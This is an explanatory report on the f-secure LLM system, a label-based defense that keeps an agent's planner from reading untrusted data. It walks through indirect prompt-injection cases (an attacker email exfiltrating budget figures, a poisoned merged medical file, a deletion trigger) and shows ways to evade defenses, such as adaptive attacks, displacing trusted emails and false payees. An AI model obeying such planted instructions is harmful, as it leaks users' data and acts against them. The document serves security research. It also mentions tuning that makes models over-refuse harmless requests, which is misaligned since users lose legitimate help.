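# The f-secure LLM system: information flow control against indirect prompt injection

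## What attack does the f-secure system address, and what does it assume?

The f-secure LLM system (the "f" is short for "flow") is a security design for AI agents, proposed by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. In these agents, a large language model (LLM) carries out a user's request step by step with tools such as email or file storage. The design targets indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. It prevents the part of the system that chooses the steps from reading anything an attacker could have written.

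Wu and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on September 27, 2024, and revised it on October 10. As of August 2025, its public record listed no journal or conference.

### The ordinary agent loop

Wu and colleagues use the term "vanilla LLM system" for an agent without special protection. It has three parts: M, the set of language models; T, the set of tools and other non-model facilities; and A, the set of users, or "principals" in the vocabulary of computer security. When a user submits a request q, the model produces each step by the rule

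s_i ← M(q, π[..i−1], γ[..i−1])

Here s_i is the i-th step, π is the execution trace (the sequence of steps the system carries out for this request), and γ is the matching sequence of outputs. π[..i−1] contains steps 1 to i−1, and γ[..i−1] contains their outputs. The model M reads the request and all earlier steps and outputs, and uses them to write the next step.

A step is either an end signal or a pair (w_i, x_i), where w_i is what to call and x_i is its input. The system makes the call, o_i ← w_i(x_i), adds the output o_i to γ, and repeats the loop. Usually w_i is a tool, but it can also be a separate model instance for a single job, such as writing a summary. Language models are not deterministic, so the same inputs can lead to different steps. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a step as a probability, Pr[s_i | M, q, π[..i−1], γ[..i−1]], and the whole trace as a random draw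 from the model. Their examples of unprotected agents follow ReAct, a widely used pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

The attack enters through the formula's third argument, the outputs γ, which come from the outside world and reach the model through the same channel as the user's request. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with conventional programs, which have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent puts everything in one context, with textual separators between the parts, and the model processes it all as one continuous sequence. This arrangement gives the user's words no privilege over those in a retrieved email, so the model can mistake text in the email for a command.

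### The budget email

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to read the emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. In the version Wu and colleagues built, the inbox holds three messages. Two come from coworkers and give the budgets of the research ($724) and marketing ($1,024) departments. The third comes from an attacker, and its subject line also mentions budgets.

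Without the third message, which the attacker sent, the agent would search the inbox in step 1, tell the manager about the marketing budget in step 2, and stop. But the attacker's message also matches the search, so its body becomes part of o_1, which the model reads before choosing step 2. The body contains text that imitates the end of a tool's result, followed by an instruction to disregard the user and send the budget figures to an outside address. The agent complies. The attacker only had to send one email, without breaking into the mailbox or tampering with the agent's code, because the agent already had permission to read and send mail.

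Giving the agent only the tools a request calls for does not help, because this errand requires permission to both search and send. Wu and colleagues ran the same attack against SecGPT, an earlier architecture that isolates third-party apps from one another, and it succeeded. SecGPT treated sending mail as an expected part of the request and classified the malicious message as benign, and the user authorized it.

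Two more of the paper's examples show that hidden text can take effect at a later step than the one that introduced it. In one, a user has the agent append an external medical file to an internal file of patient notes and send the result to a doctor. The append tool returns only a confirmation, so the model sees none of the file's text at that step. But the merged file now contains the attacker's instruction, and when the agent opens it for sending, the patient notes go to the attacker. In the other, the agent reads a report, emails it to a colleague and then deletes it. The report contains an instruction that applies only when the agent is about to delete something. The instruction has no effect on the email, but the report's text is still in γ at the deletion step, and the agent deletes the whole directory. A filter that inspected only the most recent output would miss the instruction.

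In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak, users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Indirect injection also differs from direct injection, where the malicious text is in the prompt itself. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, and research on agents has since moved toward it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 study it.

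### Why not train the model to resist?

Much of the work on defending against prompt injection tries to build models that ignore instructions that appear in data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes the main methods. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate fields with reserved delimiters and fine-tunes the model to favor the instruction field. SecAlign adds pairs of desirable and undesirable responses and trains the model to prefer the desirable one. Meta SecAlign applies the same idea to larger models. The paper also finds that such tuning can teach a model shortcuts that lead it to refuse harmless requests.

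Wu and colleagues object to this family of defenses for three reasons. A defense trained into one model does not transfer easily to another. An attacker who designs an attack against that particular defense will probably beat it. Such a defense is also extremely hard to analyze formally, because it relies on a nondeterministic model whose behavior has no well-understood guarantees.

Later tests support the prediction about tailored attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks, which try a text and revise it based on how the defended system responds. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Against StruQ, the attack worked in every case tested, though its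 goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase. The Meta SecAlign result is more relevant to agents because it comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time there, and adaptive attacks 96%.

Later tests also found defenses vulnerable to adaptive attacks, though the results were less one-sided. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and averaged the success rates of the most effective attack on each. The average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. However, that test measured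 whether models leaked secrets, not whether agents took unwanted actions.

Training has since improved. *SecPO* (2026), from October, trains models on injections generated by an adaptive attacker and reports substantially better security than Meta SecAlign against adaptive attacks, with usefulness about unchanged. Injections generated against one model can also be used to train others, which weakens the objection about transfer. The objection about guarantees still applies because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, an experiment can show that a defense is broken but cannot prove that it is robust.

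Wu and colleagues therefore assume that any untrusted text the model reads could make it do anything, and they try to secure the system around it. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) call this a system-level defense, as opposed to a model-level one, in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, which Xiao also co-authored.

### Information flow control

The f-secure system's structure comes from information flow control (IFC), a branch of computer security that is about fifty years old. Ordinary access control decides who may open a file but doesn't control what happens to the contents afterward, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. IFC attaches a label to the data and makes the label travel with it.

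Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the idea its standard mathematical form. Every piece of data belongs to a security class. A relation between classes defines the permitted flows, where A → B means that information in class A may move into class B. Anything computed from data in A and data in B belongs to their join, the lowest class into which both may flow. Suppose the classes are sets of categories such as medical, financial and criminal. A document that draws on medical and financial records gets the class {medical, financial}, and its contents may go only to places whose class includes both.

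Denning was concerned with secrecy, which means keeping information from reaching the wrong destinations. The same methods can be reversed to protect integrity, which means keeping out information from the wrong sources. Sabelfeld and Myers credit this observation to Biba. The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, tainted and untainted, and Li, Mao and Zdancewic call it the binary model in *Information Integrity Policies*.

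The f-secure experiments also use two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, ordered T ⊑ U, with the more trusted label on the left. The join, written ⊔, follows from this ordering: T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. Combined data is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted source. In the medical example, the patient notes carry T and the external file carries U, so the merged file carries U, regardless of its name or where it is stored.

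Labels are a means to a property called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for groups of users: one group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does, using a given set of commands, has any effect on what the second group sees. To check it, delete all of the first group's commands from the history and ask whether the second group's view changes. Li and colleagues restate the condition for integrity. Let a program f take a tainted input a and an untainted input b, and return a tainted output c and an untainted output d. The program is noninterfering if, for every a and a′,

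f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d)

An attacker can replace a with anything without changing d. The security property in the f-secure paper adapts this condition to agents, with the execution trace in place of d.

Noninterference is a strict condition because data can influence a result without being copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, its value afterward reveals whether a was zero, even when the assignment never runs. This is called an implicit flow, and the budget errand contains one. Whether the agent writes to the manager depends on the figures in the emails, so those figures influence the trace even if the notification quotes none of them. Noninterference forbids even this influence when the emails are untrusted.

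Strict enforcement can make a system hard to use. Labels tend to become more restrictive as data mixes, which Sabelfeld and Myers call "label creep". The usual remedy is endorsement, in which a program checks some tainted data, for instance by verifying a digital signature, and then treats it as untainted. Wu and colleagues write that a useful system will allow endorsement.

### What the attacker can do, and what the design trusts

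Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who tries to alter the execution trace and can write anything into any untrusted source at any time while the agent is working. The attacker cannot tamper with the user's request, the system's code or configuration, the tools, or the channels between components. Xiang and colleagues (2026) make much the same assumptions, with trusted prompts and a partly compromised environment.

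The f-secure design treats users and tools as trusted, and the model too as long as it has read nothing untrusted. Information from outside the system is untrusted by default, though users can make exceptions. In the budget example, the user trusts only mail from coworkers. Security depends partly on these exceptions, since a message from a coworker's hijacked account would be labeled trusted (T).

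Wu and colleagues also use "trusted" narrowly, to mean that the user believes a text contains no instructions that could set off a malicious action. They leave the question of whether its content can be trusted to be correct to earlier research.

They exclude several kinds of attack outright:

- Flaws in the tools are a matter for conventional software security.
- Interception of traffic between components is a matter for encryption protocols such as TLS.
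- Attacks on availability, which stop the system from working without redirecting it, are out of scope.
- So are attacks on the model itself. A web page might contain an instruction not to summarize it, for example, and the model instance that the system calls to write the summary might obey and refuse. The user gets no summary, but the agent has not taken a step that the attacker chose.

The list of goals also omits secrecy, even though two of the three examples end in a leak. The labels record only how far the system trusts a piece of data, not who may see it. Wu and colleagues treat the leak as a consequence of a corrupted trace. The budget figures reach the attacker because an untrusted email determined the agent's next step.

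## How does the system carry out a request?

Wu and colleagues observe that in an ordinary agent, one model both plans the steps and handles the data those steps bring in. The f-secure system assigns these jobs to separate components. The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time and reads only trusted information. The executor is rule-based code that carries out each step and may handle any data, trusted or not. A security monitor between them labels data, checks the form of every step, and decides which results the planner may read.

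### Labels and the trust boundary

The monitor bases its decisions on integrity labels. A lower label means more trust, and combined data takes the join of its sources' labels. A piece of information x with label I(x) counts as trusted if I(x) ⊑ ι, where ι (the Greek letter iota) is a chosen bound, and as untrusted otherwise. The experiments use only the labels T and U and set ι = T, so only information labeled T counts as trusted.

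The general model allows finer labels, which let the bound ι distinguish more kinds of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each label is the set of people who could have written the data, and the join is the union of those sets. Suppose ι is {user, Ana}. A note that only Ana could have edited passes the test. If someone merges it with a paragraph from a stranger, the label becomes {Ana, stranger}, which is not a subset of {user, Ana}, so the merged note fails.

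By default, ι is the label of the user's request, so the planner may read only information at least as trustworthy as that request. Each user has a separate configuration that lists exceptions for outside sources, such as mail from coworkers.

These labels depend on where data came from. The monitor does not check the text for signs of an attack, so a cleverly worded injection is no more likely to get past it than a crude one. But someone has to decide how to identify the source of each tool's output. In the paper's examples, the email search tool's results are labeled by the sender of each message, and the file reader's results by the file. The tools that send mail and delete files return only a confirmation, which Wu and colleagues label T. Labeling mail by sender works only if the sender's address is genuine. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can verify addresses with DMARC,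 a standard for detecting forged senders.

### The format of a step

Rule-based code cannot reliably run or check a plan in free-form English. The planner therefore writes each step in the Structured Executable Planning Format (SEPF), as a block of JSON, a common text format for named fields. There are five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Index | The number of the step |
| Instruction | A description of the step in ordinary language |
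| Object | The one tool that will carry out the step, or "LLM" for a tool-LLM |
| Data_input | The tool's parameters, or the material for the tool-LLM |
| Data_output | A one-sentence description of the expected result |

Data_input can hold literal values, such as an address from the user's request, and data references, such as {Data_output:1}, which stands for the result of step 1. The planner writes only the placeholder, and the monitor fetches the content when the executor runs the step. The planner can therefore send text somewhere without reading it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had already proposed this arrangement, in which a privileged model receives names such as $VAR1 while ordinary software moves the content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that later agents also use such placeholders, usually calling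 them variables.

The planner needs a rough description of what a placeholder stands for to use it sensibly, so it writes one in Data_output before the step runs. After the step runs, the monitor turns the field into a list, with the description first and the reference second. The planner can then identify {Data_output:1} as the content of report.txt, for example, without receiving any of the report's text.

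The planner needs only a reference to the data when one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve the task whatever the data turns out to be. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Emailing a file to a doctor is data-independent, but notifying a manager only if a budget exceeds $1,000 is not, because the planner needs the budget figure to choose the next step.

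Other requests need a model to process text that the planner doesn't have to read. The paper's overview gives the example of a request to summarize test.doc, an untrusted file. Step 1 reads the file, but when the planner tries to load the content, the monitor blocks it. For step 2, the planner enters "LLM" as the Object and {Data_output:1} as the input, and the executor starts a new model instance to write the summary. An instruction hidden in test.doc could still spoil the summary, but the new instance cannot add a step or call another tool.

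### The six stages

In the first stage, the user logs in and the system loads that user's label configuration, which the monitor applies in all later checks.

In the second stage, the planner writes a step according to the rule

s_i ← P(q_p, π[..i−1], γ[..i−1], σ)

Here P is the planner, and q_p is the user's request inside a prompt template that lists the tools and explains the format. As in an ordinary agent, π[..i−1] contains the earlier steps and γ[..i−1] contains their outputs. The system differs from an ordinary agent in σ, the lookup that replaces a reference with the data it refers to. The monitor controls this lookup, so the planner gets only the outputs that pass a security check.

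One output can contain several items, such as the emails that a search returns. If o_j is the output of step j and o_j^k is its k-th item, the monitor lets through

o_j|ι = { o_j^k ∈ o_j : I(o_j^k) ⊑ ι }

The planner receives the trusted items in an output but not the untrusted ones. If the output has no trusted items, the planner sees only the reference. Wu and colleagues considered a simpler rule that would reject a whole output if any part of it was untrusted. That rule would be just as secure, but a single email from a stranger would hide every coworker's email in the same search results.

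The new step's label is the join of the labels of the prompt, the earlier steps and any results that the planner loaded. Since everything the planner read was trusted, the step is also trusted. The planner can therefore reread all the earlier steps in every round, even when it cannot read what some of them returned.

The third stage is a syntax check, in which the monitor verifies that the Index is the correct integer, the Object exists, and the tool parameters and data references have the right format. If anything is wrong, the planner has to write the step again. The check covers only the form of the step. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the f-secure system does not check the integrity of every argument in a tool call, so a step that the planner wrote from trusted information can still run on untrusted data.

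In the fourth stage, the executor runs the step. The monitor first fetches the data that Data_input lists, including any untrusted data. The executor may call only the tool or model in the Object field, which in turn may use only the listed data. Each item in the new output then gets the label

I(o_i^k) = ⊔ I(q_j^k)

where the join covers every input q_j^k that went into producing that item. A summary of an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted, even though a trusted model wrote it. Because the rule applies item by item, one search can return both T and U emails. It also explains how Wu and colleagues can label a tool's confirmation T after the tool has handled an untrusted file: the confirmation is a stock phrase and contains none of the file's text.

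The fifth stage records the result. If the step succeeded, the monitor stores the output in temporary memory, adds the reference to Data_output and appends the executed step to the trace π. Tools and models cannot append steps to the trace. If the step failed, the monitor calls the planner again for a replacement. The step that enters the trace can therefore depend on whether an earlier attempt worked.

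Stages two to five repeat until the planner judges that the plan fulfills the request. The planner then issues an end signal, an SEPF step with "End Signal" as its Instruction and "None" as its Object and Data_input. If the user asked a question, the planner normally adds an "answer step" before the end signal. In this step, a tool-LLM writes the reply from the earlier results, so the user can receive an answer that the planner has never read.

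In the sixth stage, the monitor returns the results to the user and moves the stored data and its labels into main memory. The user can set a maximum number of steps to prevent a run from going on indefinitely.

### The budget request

Wu and colleagues ran their three attack examples on the f-secure system with GPT-4 Turbo, and the paper's appendix gives the full traces. The budget request took two working steps and an end signal.

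In step 1, the planner called the email search tool and requested the first three messages in the inbox rather than searching for the word "budget". The tool returned all three emails, and the monitor labeled them by sender, marking those from the research and marketing departments T and the attacker's U. The filtered output o_1|ι therefore contained only the two T emails, with their subject lines and senders. The planner read the figures $724 and $1,024 from these emails and did not receive the attacker's message.

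In step 2, the planner itself wrote an email notifying the manager that the marketing budget of $1,024 had passed the $1,000 threshold. Step 3 was the end signal. An ordinary agent would have read the attacker's instruction between steps 1 and 2, but this planner's input at that point contained only the request, its own first step and two emails from coworkers.

The planner could make this decision only because the figures came from trusted senders. If the marketing figure had come from an outside accountant whose mail was labeled U, the planner would have seen only the $724 budget and had no basis for notifying anyone. The search also returns at most three messages, so three newer emails from strangers would have filled the results and left the planner with a reference instead of figures.

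In the recorded trace, the withheld email leaves no gap or placeholder in the output of step 1. That did no harm here, but it could if the user asked to forward every email about budgets. The prompt template instructs the planner to use loaded data if there is any, and a reference only if there is none. The planner would probably forward the two emails it could read and omit the third without telling the user.

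### The merged file

The second example has no decision that depends on the data, so the planner can complete it by reference. Here medical.txt is the external file, clinical.txt contains the patient notes, and integrated.txt is the merged file that goes to the doctor. The planner wrote four steps:

| Step | Object | Data_input | What the planner could read afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | append_file | The names of the two source files and the new file | A confirmation, labeled T |
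| 2 | read_file | integrated.txt | Only the reference {Data_output:2} |
| 3 | send_gmail_message | The doctor's address, a subject line, and {Data_output:2} as the message | A confirmation, labeled T |
| 4 | None | None | (end signal) |

The merged file is labeled U because medical.txt is, so the monitor withheld its text from the planner after step 2. The planner's own description identified {Data_output:2} as the content of the merged file, so the planner put that reference in the body of the email. It took the doctor's address from the user's request. The attacker's instruction to send the file elsewhere went into the email body as ordinary text and never reached the planner, which chose the recipient.

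The system does not remove the instruction, however, so the doctor receives the patient notes with the attacker's text below them. The labels apply only inside the system, so the email arrives without its U label. If the doctor also uses an f-secure agent and trusts mail from this user, that agent would label the message T and let its planner read it.

The example also depends on the system labeling the merged file correctly. According to the main text, append_file labels the new file based on all its sources. But the tool's code in the appendix only reads the two files, writes the third and returns a confirmation, so another part of the system must do the labeling. Without the correct label, the reading step could treat the attacker's text as part of an internal file.

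The paper is inconsistent about two details of this case. In the main text, the monitor rejects the merged file right after step 1, but in the trace, the planner receives only a confirmation after step 1 and the monitor withholds the text after step 2. The appendix's summary of the label settings lists clinical.txt as untrusted, although the main text and the description of the test files treat it as trusted. The result would be the same with either label, because medical.txt alone makes the merged file untrusted.

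The third example, in which a report contains an instruction that waits for a deletion, works in much the same way. Because report.txt is untrusted, the planner uses the placeholder {Data_output:1} to email it, then deletes it by the name in the user's request. The report's text has been in temporary memory for two steps by the deletion step, but the monitor filters all stored outputs again before each new step, so the planner still cannot read it.

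## What does the paper prove, and which attacks remain possible?

In the three examples, the f-secure system stopped particular emails and files. Wu and colleagues also prove a general property, which they call execution trace non-compromise, that covers untrusted data of any kind.

Let Q be all the information that the system could draw on for a request, such as emails, files and tool descriptions. Its trusted part is

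Q|ι = { q_j ∈ Q : I(q_j) ⊑ ι }

Two sets Q₁ and Q₂ are ι-equivalent, written Q₁ ≃ Q₂, if Q₁|ι = Q₂|ι. They agree on everything trusted and may differ in any way on the rest. Definition 6.1 in the paper then requires that for every request q, every trace π and every pair of ι-equivalent sets,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Suppose Q₁ is the budget inbox with the attacker's email, and Q₂ is the same inbox with a harmless newsletter instead. The probability that the agent notifies the manager and stops must be the same for both inboxes, and so must the probability that it sends the figures to a stranger. The definition still allows bad traces. If the planner misreads a request 1% of the time when nobody is attacking, it may keep doing so, as long as untrusted data cannot change that rate.

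### The proof

Theorem 6.2 states that every f-secure LLM system has this property. Wu and colleagues prove it one step at a time, splitting each step into planning and execution.

The proof for planning shows that everything the planner reads is trusted. The prompt consists of the system's template and the user's request, so its label is within the bound ι. The outputs the planner loads have passed the monitor's filter. The labels of the earlier steps are within ι by induction. The first step takes the prompt's label, and each later step's label is a join of labels already within ι, so it is also within ι. The planner therefore gets the same inputs under Q₁ as under Q₂, and has the same probability of writing each possible next step.

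Execution is harder because a tool may read untrusted data. Wu and colleagues first show that the tool cannot edit the trace, since only the monitor can call the function that appends a step. They then show that the tool cannot turn untrusted data into trusted output. Suppose an untrusted item q_l went into an output o. By the join rule, I(q_l) ⊑ I(o). If o counted as trusted, then I(o) ⊑ ι, so I(q_l) ⊑ ι, which contradicts the assumption that q_l is untrusted. They conclude that Q₁ and Q₂ are still ι-equivalent after the step, so the same reasoning applies to the next step, and the whole trace has the same probability under both.

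The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it still holds if the model changes. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the result as "a form of noninterference" for a fixed architecture.

Under the paper's equations, untrusted data can nevertheless change a trace in two ways. Both come from this report's analysis of the equations, not from a published critique.

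### Steps that fail

Under the paper's Equation 6, the planner replaces a failed step, so only successful steps enter the trace. The proof, however, compares the probabilities that the planner *writes* a step, which can differ from the probabilities that the step enters the trace.

Suppose the planner has two reasonable ways to open an attached document, a local reader (A) and an online converter (B), and picks each with probability 0.5. With an ordinary file, each appears in half of all traces. Now an attacker supplies a malformed file that always crashes the local reader. Whenever the planner picks A, the step fails and the planner chooses again, until it picks B. The probability of A in the trace falls from 0.5 to 0, and that of B rises to 1. More generally, if the planner picks A with probability p on each try, A fails with probability f and the alternative never fails, then

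Pr[A in the trace] = p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

With p = 0.5, a file that crashes the reader half the time lowers A's share to one third. The trusted information is identical in all these cases, so the equality in Definition 6.1 fails.

Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on the availability of tools and models, which rules out crashing a reader. The theorem therefore holds only if untrusted data cannot affect whether a step succeeds, but neither the definition nor the theorem includes that condition. Without it, an attacker can shift probability among steps that the planner might have written anyway, but cannot introduce a new one.

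Garby and colleagues offer a way to judge how serious this is. They used the Lean proof checker to prove a weaker kind of noninterference for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, which attaches a label to every value. This property lets untrusted data influence whether a program finishes, but nothing else. Two sets of outcome probabilities are "compatible" under this property if some third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome. If the agent simply stopped when A failed, the probabilities for (A, B) would be (0.5, 0.5) with the ordinary file and (0, 0.5) with the malformed one. These are compatible, since (0.5, 0.5) is at least as large as both. With retries, the malformed file gives (0, 1). A set at least as large as both (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) would need at least 0.5 for A and 1 for B, a total of 1.5, so the retry loop breaks even the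 weaker property.

Garby and colleagues found a related flaw in CaMeL, a later agent design in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python code outside that interpreter. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and the loop lets an attacker repeat this until the whole secret has leaked. Their own agent avoids this by revising its program against simulated tools, whose replies it can trust, and running only the finished version on real data.

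A failure can also reach the planner as text. The f-secure paper's append_file tool returns one fixed sentence on success and another on failure, and Wu and colleagues label both as trusted (T). An attacker who fills medical.txt with bytes that the tool cannot decode could control which sentence the planner reads.

### Trusted emails that go missing

An attacker can exploit the other gap even when nothing in the system fails. In the budget example, the planner asked for the first three messages in the inbox. The newest was the research department's email ($724), followed by the marketing department's ($1,024) and the attacker's. Suppose the attacker sends two more emails, and the search returns the newest messages first. The three results are then the two new attacker emails and the research department's. The monitor withholds the attacker's emails as usual, so the planner reads only one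 trusted figure, $724. Because that is under the limit, the planner ends the task without notifying the manager.

Both coworkers' emails are still in the inbox, unchanged, so the trusted information is the same as before, but the notification no longer appears in the trace. The attacker's emails contained no instructions, and the planner read neither of them.

The proof misses this case because it tracks only the content of each item. The research email's T label is reasonable because no untrusted text entered it, but the label doesn't record that the untrusted emails around it affect which trusted emails appear in the results. This is an implicit flow, like Denning's example of an assignment that reveals something by not running. Because the search goes through the whole inbox, a strict reading of the join rule would label every result U. That would prevent the implicit flow, but it would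 also stop the planner from reading any email.

The availability exclusion fits this attack less well, because the search tool works as it should. A better repair would be to have the tool select mail from trusted senders before applying the limit of three, so that strangers' emails could no longer displace coworkers' emails.

Implicit flows are easy to overlook, even in systems designed to track them. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program for CaMeL sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send an email that depends on the variable.

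### The right steps with the wrong values

A more practical limit has nothing to do with gaps in the proof. A user asks the agent to pay the invoice in a file from outside the company. An f-secure planner could write this plan:

1. Read the file. The content is untrusted, so the planner gets only {Data_output:1}.
2. Have a tool-LLM find the account number in {Data_output:1}.
3. Have a tool-LLM find the amount in {Data_output:1}.
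4. Send the amount in {Data_output:3} to the account in {Data_output:2}.
5. End.

If an attacker has replaced the account number in the file, the money goes to the attacker. The trace is the same as it would be without the attack, because step 4 contains placeholders and not the values behind them, and so execution trace non-compromise still holds.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes data injection attacks, in which the attacker supplies false information rather than an instruction, and the agent acts on it while trying to help the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds an attacker's guide. An f-secure planner would not read the guide, but it could have a tool-LLM extract the command and pass it to a tool that runs shell commands. A fixed trace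 gives little protection there, because the command passed to that single step is itself a program.

The f-secure system allows this because the syntax check covers an argument's form, not its origin. Hiding data behind placeholders does not solve the problem by itself. Costa and colleagues tested several planners, including their own FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables and checks labels before consequential tool calls. With those checks turned off, every planner allowed practical attacks.

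How much of this counts as a security failure is a matter of definition. Classical integrity forbids any influence of untrusted inputs on trusted outputs, and Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, points out that a useful agent breaks this rule by design, since it pays the amount that an invoice states. Dongol instead compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent passes if everything an attacker can make it do is something an attacker could also make the reference agent do. For the request "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", Dongol considers four invoices:

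| What the invoice contains | Dongol's verdict if the agent obeys |
|---|---|
| Ordinary payment details | Accepted |
| An instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Accepted |
| An instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Rejected |
| An instruction to delete Bob's email afterward | Rejected |

The changed payee is acceptable under this standard because an attacker could get the same payment from the reference agent by writing Mallory's name in the payee field. Of the four cases, the f-secure design blocks those that are unacceptable under the standard and leaves the others possible. The invoice cannot add a payment or a deletion because the planner never reads it, but a false payee field or an instruction to the tool-LLM can change who gets paid.

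Other designs have the same limit. Garby and colleagues ran their agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers reported the same kind of case and placed it outside their threat model. Labels can prevent the payment only by keeping all untrusted file contents out of payments, which also makes the task impossible when nobody has tampered with the file.

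A tool argument can also be wrong when its label is correct. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes cases in which an agent, without any attack, puts a value from trusted material in the wrong argument. It proposes requiring that the user's intent authorize each argument that carries authority, such as a recipient, and that the value come from a source permitted for that role.

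Bad arguments can do more harm because f-secure has no confidentiality labels. Suppose the user asks the agent to send patient notes to the address in an outside hospital's letter. The planner can pass the notes and the address by reference, and no f-secure rule prevents private notes from going to an address that an attacker wrote. Costa and colleagues describe labels that could support such a rule. Each label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and when data is combined, only people on every source's list may read the result. A monitor could then check whether the recipient is on the list.

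Wu and colleagues concede that the tool-LLMs remain as vulnerable to injection as any other model. Their example is a refusal to summarize a page, but a false summary would be worse. Hidden text in a document could make a tool-LLM understate a risk or tell the user to call a fraudulent phone number. The user might then act on the reply and be harmed, even though the agent took only the planned steps.

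### The InjecAgent test

Wu and colleagues tested the design on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. In "direct harm" cases, the attacker wants the agent to call a damaging tool. In "data stealing" cases, the agent is supposed to collect private data and send it out. The base setting uses the bare instruction, and the enhanced setting adds a fixed prompt meant to strengthen it. The tools were simulated, with outputs taken from the dataset. These are the overall attack success rates:

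| Model | Ordinary agent, base | Ordinary agent, enhanced | f-secure, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 67.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.7% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.9% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |

The results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four. The rates for the ordinary agent are therefore weak evidence about agents in use now.

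The 0% attack success rates depend less on the model, but they are less informative than they look. Wu and colleagues labeled every tool output in this test untrusted (U), so the planner never saw an injection, and even a planner that obeyed every instruction it read would have scored 0%. The test confirms that the software keeps outputs labeled U from the planner. It doesn't cover outputs that mix trusted and untrusted items, false values in arguments, or wrong labels. For this benchmark, Wu and colleagues reported only attack success, not how often the agent still completed the user's task.

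Data stealing also failed in every enhanced case against the ordinary agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it succeeded in 26.2% of base cases. The model apparently resisted the "stronger" wording, and a different wording might have worked. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows more generally that defenses with the same 0% attack success rate can differ greatly, using two small sets of defenses. One relied on a keyword filter and the model's refusals, and it also blocked every legitimate action. The other used rules that the model could not override, and it allowed every legitimate action.

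### Attackers who adapt, and labels that are wrong

Testing a defense on a fixed set of attacks shows only how well it resists those attacks. Defenses built into models looked strong on such tests until Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the defense. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenses built around models have also mostly been tested on fixed attacks. It proposes that testers should know the defense's rules, try to forge the origin of data, pressure users into approving actions, and look for side channels. Forged senders and the two gaps described above would be natural starting points for testing the f-secure system.

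Narisetty and colleagues also carried out a small test of this kind. Their target was Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A model writes that list and can widen it during the task. Their attack tried to exploit this by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already approved. They ran it on three AgentDojo suites with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and averaged three runs:

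| Condition | Banking | Slack | Workspace | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0% | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the evidence is weak. The test used eight user tasks per suite, one weak model and one handwritten attack. The workspace suite adds nothing to the comparison, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defense. The attack may also have been weak, because Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They did not test automatically optimized attacks, or attacks that use only actions the agent is already allowed to take.

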